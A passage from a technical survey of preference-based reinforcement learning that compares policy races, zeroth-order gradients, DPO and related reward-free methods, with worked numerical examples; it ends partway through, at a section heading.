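Steps 2 to 5 form a *race*, which saves effort by dropping clear winners and losers early. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that a race picks the policies that beat the most rivals with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ chosen by the designer. The proof assumes that no win rate is exactly one half and that the limit on runs is high enough. The number of runs needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between a win rate and one half. Recognizing a win rate of 51% therefore takes about 100 times as many runs as recognizing one of 60%.

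If the policies form a cycle, the selected group still either contains the Smith set (one definition of the best options) or lies within it. These guarantees apply only to a single race, and the researchers did not prove that the search as a whole converges on a good policy.

### The cost of comparing two policies

The confidence intervals come from *Hoeffding's inequality*. For n independent comparisons, the probability that the observed win rate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To estimate a win rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the learner needs

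2e^(−2n × 0.01) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 184.4,

or 185 comparisons. The inequality is cautious because it holds for any true win rate. The usual normal approximation gives about 96. But even 185 comparisons are not enough to tell which policy is better if the observed win rate is 55%. Estimating it to within 0.01 would take 18,445.

Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically took three to five seconds per answer, so 185 comparisons would take about 9 to 15 minutes. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so estimating all their win rates this precisely would take 3,885 comparisons, or about 3 to 5.5 hours of judging for one batch. A race can stop comparing a pair earlier when one policy wins much more often, but the search needs many batches.

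Busa-Fekete and colleagues used a program to judge trajectories, so each comparison took almost no effort. Their algorithm compares every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other, so 185 runs of each give 34,225 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each trajectory appears in many of them. Hoeffding's inequality therefore guarantees no more precision than it does for 185 separate pairs. With a human judge, it would make more sense to use each trajectory in only one comparison per rival policy.

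Even with a program as judge, the races were short. The limit started at three runs per policy and never exceeded 100. After three runs the confidence interval is wider than ±0.5, so the algorithm cannot settle any pair and raises the limit by a quarter for the next race. After 100 runs, with seven policies and the chosen δ of 0.2, the basic formula still gives an interval of about ±0.23, so the algorithm can settle only pairs with an observed win rate above 73% or below 27%. The experiments used refinements that narrow these intervals, but the evolution strategy probably often had to work with an incomplete ranking. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspected that very reliable races are unnecessary, since later batches can correct a bad selection.

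### Why old comparisons are no use for new policies

The algorithm has to collect new comparisons for each new batch of policies, because the new policies produce different trajectories. The old answers still hold for the old trajectories, but the algorithm can't infer from them how the judge would compare the new ones.

A utility function solves this problem by scoring the new trajectories. Wilson and colleagues solve it with their distance function, which lets the learner calculate the probability of an old answer under any new θ, so each answer continues to affect the posterior. A race, however, produces only a win rate for two particular policies. The 2014 article suggests training a model to replace the judge in some comparisons, but the method would then rely on a surrogate.

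In return, the race requires no assumptions about what the judge values. The designer doesn't have to choose features for a utility function, a distance between states or a formula for the judge's errors. The judge can apply any standard, including one that leaves some trajectories incomparable.

The race assumes that win rates are the right way to rank policies. If the judge prefers quick deliveries, the race would select the coffee robot's short route no matter how bad a spill was.

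Needing new comparisons would be less of a problem if judges were cheaper. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) replaces numerical rewards with pairwise judgments in an evolutionary search. It cites evidence that language models often agree with people on such comparisons, so they can serve as judges without further training. The search still needs as many judgments, but each costs much less than one from a person.

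### Cancer treatment again

Busa-Fekete and colleagues returned to the chemotherapy simulation, this time comparing their method with the earlier ranking method and two learners that used numerical rewards: the same evolutionary search and SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers trained each method on up to 5,000 simulated treatments, tested its policy on 300 new patients, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average share of patients who died in the 2013 experiments.

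| Method | Six months of treatment | Twelve months of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search with comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Ranking of actions (Fürnkranz and colleagues) | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| Evolutionary search with numerical rewards | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| SARSA with numerical rewards | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Best constant dose | 31.8% | 76.6% |

Over six months, the same kind of search led to about a quarter fewer deaths when it used comparisons instead of rewards. The researchers had tuned the settings for expected numerical utility, so tuning doesn't explain the advantage. No other method achieved both lower toxicity and a smaller tumour on average.

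The advantage nearly disappeared over twelve months. One possible reason is that if 71% of patients die under each policy, about half of all pairs contain two deaths and give no information about which policy is better.

The 2014 article used different settings and allowed 10,000 simulated treatments. SARSA learned fastest, and its total reward was similar to that of other methods. During roughly the first 4,000 treatments, patients survived more often under the two methods that used comparisons. When the researchers changed the simulation so that fewer patients died, these two methods earned no more reward than constant or random doses, but their patients survived most often.

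Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the numerical reward did not reflect the real objective in that version of the simulation. This is plausible, but it also means that the methods were optimizing different objectives. The comparison rule puts survival first, so learners that follow it should do well when they are judged on survival. The experiment is better evidence against that reward formula than against numerical rewards in general.

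### Estimating a direction instead of a winner

A race can show that one policy beats another, but not by how much, or how to change the parameters to improve further. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate both from comparisons. Each round has five steps:

1. Make a small change to the policy's parameters in a random direction.
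2. Run the original and the changed policy N times each, and pair up the trajectories.
3. Ask M people to judge each pair.
4. Convert each pair's share of votes into a difference in reward, and average these differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference is the logarithm of the odds.
5. Move the parameters in the chosen direction if the average favours the changed policy, and in the opposite direction if it favours the original. The larger the average, the larger the step.

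Steps 3 and 4 can reverse the result of a race. Suppose 60% of people prefer a quick, clean delivery to a slow one, and 99% prefer a slow delivery to a spill. If a tenth of the short trips end in a spill, the short route has a win rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 54%, and wins the race. But the log odds are 0.41 in favour of a quick delivery and 4.60 against a spill. The weighted average of these log odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, which slightly favours the long route because the near-unanimous preference against spills outweighs the mild preference for speed.

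This depends on knowing the formula that relates votes to rewards. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) addresses the case in which that formula is unknown.

Zhang and Ying also proved how quickly the method approaches a policy that no small change would improve, though this need not be the best policy overall. With d parameters, trajectories of H steps and T rounds, the squared slope of expected reward is at most of the order of

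Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

If the number of parameters doubles, keeping each term the same size takes twice as many rounds, eight times as many pairs per round and about sixteen times as many people per pair, or roughly 256 times as many judgments in total. The formula is an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer judgments in practice, but it shows why comparison-based search becomes difficult for large policies. Wirth and colleagues put the practical limit for direct policy search at around a hundred parameters.

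### Training on a fixed set of comparisons

Large neural networks need a different approach. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, train a policy on comparisons that people have already made. Like Wilson and colleagues, they want the policy to be closer to the preferred trajectory than to the other one. But they measure the distance differently. At each state recorded in a trajectory segment, they compare the action the policy would take with the action in the recording, and then average over the steps. If d₁ is the distance to the preferred segment and d₂ the distance to the other, the policy's score is

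log logistic(λd₂ − d₁).

The factor λ is less than 1. Without it, distances of 1 and 2 would score the same as distances of 11 and 12, although in the second case the policy resembles neither segment. With λ = 0.5, the logistic term is 50% in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

The learner can calculate this score, and how a small change in each parameter would affect it, without running the policy. One calculation then shows how to adjust all the parameters, whereas Zhang and Ying's method tests one random direction per round. The learner can reuse the same comparisons at every step, because each one gives a score for any policy.

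An and colleagues used 100 to 500 human comparisons per task in simulated robotics. Their method matched or outperformed methods that fit a reward model on every task they tested. It also trained a preference model on these comparisons and used it to label many more pairs, so it is not purely direct in the survey's terms. Direct preference optimization also trains on a fixed set of comparisons but doesn't need such a model.

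Wilson and colleagues' method has features of both kinds. It reuses every answer and follows the slope of a formula, but it also runs its policies in a simulator and chooses new questions for the judge.

Training on a fixed set of comparisons saves the judge's time, but the judge never sees what the new policy does. If the trained coffee robot tries a third route that appears in none of them, the score doesn't show whether that route is safe. A race would run the new policy, so the judge would see any spills.

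## What each approach costs, and how firm the division is

Learning from comparisons requires a judge's time, trajectories for the agent to learn from, and prior knowledge from the designer. A method that needs less of one usually needs more of another, so the most efficient approach depends on the task.

### Judgments, trajectories and prior knowledge

Fitting a utility function cut the demonstrations that Akrour and colleagues' maze robot needed from 140 to 39, but the robot made about 2,700 practice runs between demonstrations. This saved 101 judgments but added about 2,600 runs, so it is worthwhile only if a judgment takes more effort than about 26 runs. That is almost certainly true in a simulator, but it may not be with a real robot that someone has to carry back to the start each time.

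Wirth and colleagues observe that many algorithms don't account for this difference. Some have the judge evaluate every trajectory the agent produces. Others fully optimize the policy for the current utility function before each question, which saves judgments but wastes trajectories early on, when the utility function is still mostly wrong.

A compromise is to ask a question after each small improvement in the policy. Wirth and colleagues' 2016 method did this on acrobot, a two-part pendulum, using 150 trajectories and 16 comparisons over 15 rounds. It also kept its old trajectories and rescored them whenever the utility function changed. Most other methods that work without a model of the environment could not do this.

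*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a single algorithm can trade off the number of judgments against the number of trajectories. The algorithm, PEPS, works backwards from the last step of a task. For each state, it rewards the agent artificially for getting there, so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn how. Once there, the agent tries two actions, each followed by the best policy found so far, and the judge compares the outcomes.

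One version of PEPS moves on from a state once it has found a good enough action. Another keeps making comparisons there for a fixed number of attempts. In a task with 100 states and ten steps per attempt, the proven upper limit on comparisons is about ten times higher for the second version. But if the final policy has to be very accurate, the second version's upper limit on steps in the environment is much lower, because it doesn't waste visits to the state.

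A utility function can also reduce the number of trajectories needed when they are hard to collect. Wirth and colleagues describe a robot arm that Kupcsik and colleagues taught in 2015 to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting, walking or running. The learner fitted a utility function over the policy's parameters, so it could score a new policy without moving the arm. Performance levelled off after 80 policy updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not determine how many comparisons this took. The method suits only policies with few parameters, because its statistical model needs too much data when there are many.

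The survey's summary table lists prior knowledge and other requirements for 15 methods or pairs of closely related methods. Grouping its entries by what each method learns gives these totals:

| | Policy | Preference model | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods listed | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Judge evaluates every trajectory | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Designer supplies a policy with adjustable parameters | 2 | 0 | 3 |
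| Needs a known transition function, or a simulator that can start in any state | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Needs a finite list of actions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No special requirement listed | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One of the three utility methods in the third row can use a large set of recorded transitions instead of a policy with adjustable parameters.

Utility methods do not clearly require less prior knowledge. More than half of them need a model of how the environment works, usually because they plan a robot's movements or choose moves in a board game. The table also leaves out two important kinds of prior knowledge: the features that most utility methods need and the distance function in Wilson and colleagues' method.

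Only the method of Christiano and colleagues and the 2016 method of Wirth and colleagues have no special requirement. Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-made features with neural networks, but needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons. The 2016 method generated its own features, 300 of them for acrobot, each measuring how close the pendulum was to a position it had already visited.

### Does a utility function get more from each comparison?

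Wirth and colleagues favour utility functions because they generalize from the judge's answers to new behaviour. They consider utilities that act as rewards especially promising where nobody can define a good set of policy parameters, because such utilities let the learner use efficient reinforcement learning algorithms. They think direct policy search usually needs more trajectories because it does not use the order of events within them.

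The coffee robot shows why generalizing can save comparisons. Suppose it has 100 routes, each with a known length and spill risk. The judge never makes mistakes and cares only about steps and spills. A spill is as bad as some multiple of 5 steps, from 5 to 80, which gives 16 possibilities. Each well-chosen question can rule out half of those remaining, so a learner that generalizes needs only four answers to work out how many steps a spill is worth and rank all 100 routes. A learner that records only which route won needs at least 99 comparisons to find the best one, because each comparison can eliminate only one route. If another route opens, the learner that generalizes can rank it immediately, while the other needs another comparison.

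All of this saving comes from assuming that only steps and spills matter. If the judge also dislikes routes through a meeting room, the first learner will rank some routes wrongly however many more answers it gets. This is an example of *misspecification*, where no model in the chosen class matches the truth. The learner that compares routes directly would learn the judge's dislike even if nobody had anticipated it.

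Wilson and colleagues' method also reuses answers, but without fitting a utility function. The survey's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer methods that reuse answers, but it doesn't show that they need to fit a utility function.

In the survey, the number of comparisons needed varies enormously between problems. On standard test problems such as balancing a pole, the best methods typically needed 5 to 40 comparisons to find an optimal policy. In chess, the designers had reduced each position to 15 features, but the best results still required 2.12 million comparisons, or about 140,000 per feature.

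The chess comparisons came from existing databases of annotated games, so the learner did not need a judge. A person taking three to five seconds per answer would need roughly 1,800 to 2,900 hours to make 2.12 million comparisons. The resulting chess program approached the strength of a near-optimal, hand-made evaluation function. Wirth and colleagues recommend this kind of learning where noisy comparisons are plentiful, but if the policy has to be optimal, they suggest using it only for a first solution that another method can refine.

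These figures do not measure the efficiency of the approaches. In the standard test problems, a program usually made the comparisons from the true returns, whereas chess annotators make mistakes and disagree. Chess is also a much harder task. But the chess program did learn a utility function, so learning one can still require an enormous number of comparisons.

### Head-to-head results

Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms could not be compared satisfactorily in 2017. Researchers had tested them on different tasks, and even results on the same task were usually not comparable because papers changed the noise, the features or the rules for ending an attempt. Many algorithms also ignored part of the problem, such as how to generalize to new states or which questions to ask.

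A few experiments compared approaches directly. In the acrobot experiment described earlier, the 2016 utility method of Wirth and colleagues did much better than *EPMC*, which the survey classifies as learning a preference model. The two methods also differed in how they represented policies and explored, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the utility function. The 2016 paper's other comparison with an earlier method, on a small grid, was between two utility methods.

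Novoseller and colleagues also found that their utility method clearly outperformed *EPMC*. They ran each algorithm 100 times on three simulated tasks: a river in which the agent must swim against the current, randomly generated environments with ten states, and mountain car. They measured how much reward the agent collected while it was learning. *EPMC* was at a disadvantage by this measure because it explores by taking random actions. It also assumes that the two trajectories in a comparison start in the same state, but each mountain car run started in a random one. Novoseller and colleagues make the general claim cautiously, writing only that utility methods "may be more sample efficient".

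Xu and colleagues then tested PEPS against both of these methods. PEPS doesn't fit a utility function to the judge's answers, but it outperformed both on a 4 × 4 grid and in random environments with 20 states. In the random environments, it led by more than two standard deviations. On the grid, it almost always found the optimal policy when the simulated judge made few errors. Each method had the same number of attempts at the task, rather than the same number of comparisons, so the results don't directly test how much each learned from an answer.

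Xu and colleagues suggest that PEPS outperformed the other two methods because of how it explores. Those methods need good estimates of long-term value before they can explore efficiently, so in a short experiment they explore almost at random. PEPS deliberately visits one state after another. If they are right, differences in exploration may also account for some of the advantage that Novoseller and colleagues found.

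An and colleagues' robotics results, described earlier, are further evidence against a general advantage for utility functions, although their policy learner was not purely direct.

Later reviews have not settled the question. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) repeats that learning a policy directly can be highly inefficient, and concentrates on utility functions. It describes the first benchmark for testing preference-based algorithms consistently. The benchmark's simulated judge can make random mistakes, give more weight to recent rewards, or skip a pair when neither segment earns enough reward. The main experiments compared Christiano and colleagues' method with a later one that also fits a neural-network utility function. Both did well only when the judge made no errors. These results don't show whether preference models or direct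 policy learning would have coped better.

An experiment can isolate the effect of what is learned only if it gives each approach the same comparisons, exploration method and kind of policy. None of the experiments on acrobot, the river or the grids did this. Particular utility methods outperformed *EPMC* in them, but the survey's more general case for utility functions still rests mainly on its argument about generalization.

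### One method under several names

The comparisons are also hard to interpret because researchers classify the same method differently. Novoseller and colleagues list *EPMC* as a utility method, so by their classification they compared two utility methods. They also list Kupcsik and colleagues' work on handing over objects under direct optimization of policy parameters, whereas the survey lists it under utility functions.

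Akrour and colleagues' method has also been given both labels. Fürnkranz and colleagues described it as a form of policy search, but the 2017 survey lists it under utility functions. Both descriptions are accurate, because the robot fits a utility function and then searches for a policy that scores highly on it. In their preliminary survey of 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz called the method policy search and also classified it as value-based.

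That survey also classified policy iteration on ranked actions as value-based. It described the learner as estimating a function U(s, a, a′) in place of numerical action values. The function is 1 if action a has a higher long-term value than a′ in state s and 0 otherwise. For the same algorithm, the 2017 survey wrote the function as C(a ≻ a′ | s) and called it a preference model, treating it as a prediction of the judge's preference. Both functions take a state and two actions and indicate which action is better.

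Even the 2017 survey does not apply this division consistently. Its discussion of how to optimize a policy groups the preference-model methods with those that assume a utility function for the outcome of a state or action. This is partly justified, since the coffee robot's weighted votes gave each option a number and the robot chose the option with the highest. Unlike an ordinary utility, however, an action's score depends on the other actions available and can't be compared with scores in another state.

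Wilson and colleagues' method was classified as "relational" in the 2013 survey, because it compares policies without giving them a utility, and as direct policy learning in 2017. But we can also describe it in terms of utility, because each possible target policy can be used to score every trajectory by how closely it matches the target's behaviour. Unlike an ordinary utility method, it doesn't need a second stage to find a policy, because the learner already has one for each set of scores.

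### Three questions to ask about a method

These disagreements are easier to resolve if we ask what each method assumes about the person, what it stores after the person answers, and what it optimizes. The table lists the answers for six methods.

| Method | Assumed about the person | Stored | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | Ranks trajectories by a weighted sum of features | Rankings and the weights of a utility function | The policy's utility, plus a bonus for new behaviour |
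| Christiano and colleagues | Compares summed rewards, with some random answers | Comparisons and reward networks | The policy's expected fitted reward |
| Policy iteration on ranked actions | Prefers the outcomes of the better action more often | A classifier for each pair of actions | The classifiers' predictions, whose votes then choose the action |
| Wilson and colleagues | Prefers behaviour closer to a target policy | Comparisons and a probability distribution over policies | The probability that a policy is the target |
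| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | Can say which trajectory is better, or that they are incomparable | Win rates for the current batch of policies | The number of rivals a policy beats |
| Xu and colleagues | Prefers the better policy's trajectories more often, by a margin that grows with its advantage in expected reward | The best action found in each state | Each action's record against the others in that state |

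The answer to the first question indicates which mistakes more data cannot correct. For example, the judge may care about something missing from Akrour and colleagues' features or from Wilson and colleagues' distance function.

Earlier human judgments remain useful after the policy changes if the method stores a utility function or a distribution over policies, but not if it stores win rates. Whether judgments can be reused affects how many a method needs more directly than the label "utility function" does.

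The errors that can do the most harm depend on what a method optimizes. With a fitted reward, the main risk is that the policy learns behaviour the reward scores too highly. A race between policies avoids this, but it can select a policy that won a few comparisons by luck.

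## How direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model

The standard way to train a language model on comparisons is to fit a utility function and then maximize it. Developers start with a model already trained on examples of good responses. It writes two responses to each prompt, and people pick the better one. The developers then make a reward model by copying the language model and replacing the copy's last layer with one that outputs a single number. They fit the reward model to people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the original model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) as one of the most widely adopted algorithms for this. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy.

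If we treat the prompt as a state s and the whole response as one action a, the second stage maximizes the *KL-regularized objective*:

expected r(s, a) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the fitted reward, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) over the policy's own responses. The penalty keeps the policy close to responses on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring response every time.

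Suppose X, Y and Z, the three options with utilities 0, ln 2 and ln 4, are the possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1. The reference policy has an expected utility of 0.49 and no penalty. A policy that always chooses Z has a utility of 1.39, but its penalty is log(1 / 0.2), or 1.61, so its total is −0.22. The best policy chooses Z more often than the reference policy does, but not always.

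The two-stage method requires training several language models and generating text throughout the second stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that training the policy with a single loss can replace both stages. Their method, DPO, soon became popular, and Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, list Llama 3 and OLMo among the large projects that adopted it.

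### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective, which researchers already knew:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) / β) / N(s)

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by N(s) so that the probabilities add up to 1. N(s) is the sum of π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) / β) over all possible responses.

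To see why this policy is optimal, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + β log N(s)

If we put this expression for r into the objective, the terms containing π_ref cancel. For any policy π, the objective then equals

β log N(s) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect N(s), and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π is π*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same argument in terms of minimizing a loss.

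The formula for π* is hard to use directly because N(s) includes every possible response. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by using the formula for the reward instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response a₁ to response a₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same term, β log N(s), so it cancels:

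Pr(a₁ ≻ a₂ | s) = logistic( β log(π*(a₁ | s) / π_ref(a₁ | s)) − β log(π*(a₂ | s) / π_ref(a₂ | s)) )

This expresses people's choices in terms of two policies, with no reward model. The developer replaces π* with the policy π being trained and looks for the π that makes the recorded choices most probable. If a₁ is the response that people preferred, the DPO loss for one comparison is

−log logistic( β log(π(a₁ | s) / π_ref(a₁ | s)) − β log(π(a₂ | s) / π_ref(a₂ | s)) )

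This is the loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model, with β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the policy's *implicit reward*. A language model can compute the probability of any given response, so calculating the loss doesn't require generating new text.

Only the last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, and other models of choice can replace it. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a loss for rankings of more than two responses, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) covers pairs that people judge to be equal.

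### The three options again

For X, Y and Z, the exponentials of the utilities are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9. Dividing each product by 1.9 gives the optimal policy.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimal probability | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
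| Log of optimal / reference | −0.64 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The last row contains the implicit rewards. Each differs from the option's utility by 0.64, the logarithm of 1.9, but the differences between options are correct. Y is 0.69 above X, and Z is 0.69 above Y. Anyone who has both policies can therefore recover the utility differences without seeing any comparisons.

The missing constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy either. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every group of reward functions that differ only in this way includes one that DPO can represent. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determines which one.

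β controls how far the policy moves. At β = 5, the optimal probabilities are 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24, close to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the policy chooses Z more than 99% of the time.

The loss controls how probabilities change relative to the reference policy, so the preferred response can remain the less likely one. Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and people prefer the unlikely one two times in three. With β = 1, the optimal policy doubles the odds of the preferred response, which raises its probability only to 0.18. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how often a policy shifts the odds towards the preferred response, but they caution that such shifts do not by themselves show that the policy's responses have improved.

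### What each comparison does to the policy

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the step is proportional to the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the other response would be preferred. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and this probability is one half for every comparison. A comparison that the implicit rewards already predict correctly with high confidence hardly changes the policy.

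These weights also explain why training stops at the optimal policy. There, the implicit rewards predict that people will prefer Z to X four times in five, so a comparison has a weight of 0.2 when someone chooses Z and 0.8 when someone chooses X. People choose Z four times as often, so the opposing changes cancel. If every comparison had the same weight, the probability of Z would keep rising relative to that of X without limit. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weights, the language model could degenerate.

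### DPO in the older division

DPO is a form of direct policy learning in the 2017 survey's terms, because it changes the policy without first fitting a surrogate. But like methods that fit a utility function, it assumes that each response has a utility and that the difference between two utilities determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' method, which races policies against each other, does not need this assumption.

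DPO stores only a policy, but computing implicit rewards also requires the reference policy. With both policies, a developer can score a new response without asking anyone, which a race cannot do. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) treat DPO and the two-stage method as two solutions to the problem defined in the survey.

DPO also has no active search. It updates only the policy, using a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't try new behaviour or choose questions. Shi and colleagues also analyse an online version, which does compare new responses during training.

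Ideally, the responses in the comparisons come from the reference policy. But developers often reuse public comparisons of responses from another model, and that model may not be available. When it isn't, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference policy by training a language model on the preferred responses alone.

Removing the reward model also has a disadvantage. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that DPO can learn only from preference data, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can use any reward. For example, if a program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, a reinforcement learning algorithm can use the result directly. A developer using DPO would first have to use the results to pair better answers with worse ones.

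### When the two methods give the same policy

DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy only if they use the same comparisons, reference policy and β. Shi and colleagues also require that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the language model can represent the optimal policy. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization in both stages.

These conditions often fail in practice. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 175-billion-parameter language model whose reward model had only 6 billion parameters. A reward model that much smaller may be unable to represent distinctions that the policy could.

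The reference policy must also give every relevant response a probability above zero. If it never produces Z, the penalty for producing Z is infinite, so the optimal policy never produces Z either, however much people like it. The implicit reward of Z would be undefined, because it would depend on the logarithm of 0/0. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that implicit rewards are also unreliable when the reference policy gives a response a very small probability.

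Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that people's choices don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model for the two methods to agree. Both methods fit the same logistic formula, so they can make the same mistake.

For example, the earlier judge preferred Y to X and Z to Y two times in three, but Z to X nine times in ten. The best-fitting utilities were about 0.9 apart for neighbouring options. With β = 1 and the same reference policy, both methods then choose X, Y and Z with probabilities of about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They agree even though no utilities reproduce the judge's choices.

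Wills and colleagues test for this problem by adding, for any three responses, the log odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Some set of utilities fits the preferences exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every set of three responses. For this judge, the sum is ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 9, or about −0.81. They show that a larger model can reduce other errors but cannot remove this one, because it comes from giving each response a single score.

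### Learning without a reward model in tasks with many steps

DPO treats a response as one action, so it doesn't have to consider how that action affects later states. Three methods from 2023 remove the separate reward model in tasks where actions do affect later states, such as controlling a robot.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning usually fits a second function besides the reward. This is Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward in terms of Q:

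r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state. If the coffee robot expects a total reward of 3 when it takes a step and 4 from the state it reaches, then without discounting the step's reward must be 3 − 4 = −1. The learner can fit Q directly to people's choices by using these differences as the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. It alternates between fitting Q and improving its estimates of V, so it still does reinforcement learning but needs no reward network.

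Because comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every reward, the implied rewards can keep rising together without changing any prediction, and the values of Q rise with them. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalizing the squares of the implied rewards. Without the penalty, the score on one task with a simulated hopping robot fell from 74 to 10. The penalized method matched or outperformed their own version with a separate reward network on six of eight tasks with human comparisons, and it used about 20% fewer parameters.

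Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove reinforcement learning as well. They assume that people judge segments by regret, which Knox and colleagues had found to describe human choices better than summed reward. Under this assumption, a segment's score is the sum of the optimal advantages of its actions. If the objective also includes a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping actions varied, the optimal advantage has a simple form:

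A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The learner can score a segment by adding up the discounted log-probabilities of its actions under the policy. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the other segment 0.4 and 0.5. With α = 1 and no discounting, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices more likely, without estimating the value of any state.

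Fitting the policy directly also determines the overall level of the advantages, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state. The learner therefore avoids the endless loops that can result from using slightly wrong advantages as a reward.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with a robot arm. When learning from images, training took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for a method that fits a reward first. When learning from recorded positions, with one comparison for every two segments, it did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. But these comparisons came from a program that compared segments by regret, which matches the method's assumption.

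The results with human comparisons were mixed. The method clearly led on one of four simulated walking and hopping tasks, but on another it scored 48 while two methods with reward models scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences on that task did not follow regret, because a single person had chosen according to rules planned in advance.

Many policies can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, and some of them favour actions that never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving less weight to the score of the rejected segment, a technique they took from An and colleagues. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), which builds on their method, also identifies these multiple solutions as a weakness. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a KL-regularized version of their loss to learn safe policies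 from recorded data.

An and colleagues' method, described earlier, had its largest advantage in a task where a simulated hand with 24 separately controlled movements manipulates a pen. It scored 75.7 on average, compared with 48.0 for the best method that fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. A standard algorithm that received the true rewards scored only 52.6. An and colleagues suspect that methods that estimate values perform poorly with so many movements. They also adapted their method to a language model, and people rated the results slightly better than PPO's, but they call that experiment preliminary.

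All four methods predict the judge's choice by applying the logistic function to the difference between two scores. They differ in how they calculate the scores and in what they train.

| Method | Assumed basis of the judge's choice | Score of an option | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (DPO) | Utility of the response | β log(π / π_ref) | Policy |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Summed reward | Sum of Q(s, a) − γV(s′) | Q and V, then a policy |
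| Hejna and colleagues | Regret | Discounted sum of α log π(a \| s) | Policy |
| An and colleagues | Closeness to the desired policy | Minus the average distance from the policy's actions | Preference model, then a policy |

Hejna and Sadigh derive DPO from their method for tasks that consist of a single action, and Hejna and colleagues derive it from theirs for segments that are one step long and start in the same state. An and colleagues' score does not come from a utility function, so they do not claim that their method finds the policy with the highest reward.

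### When every comparison looks certain

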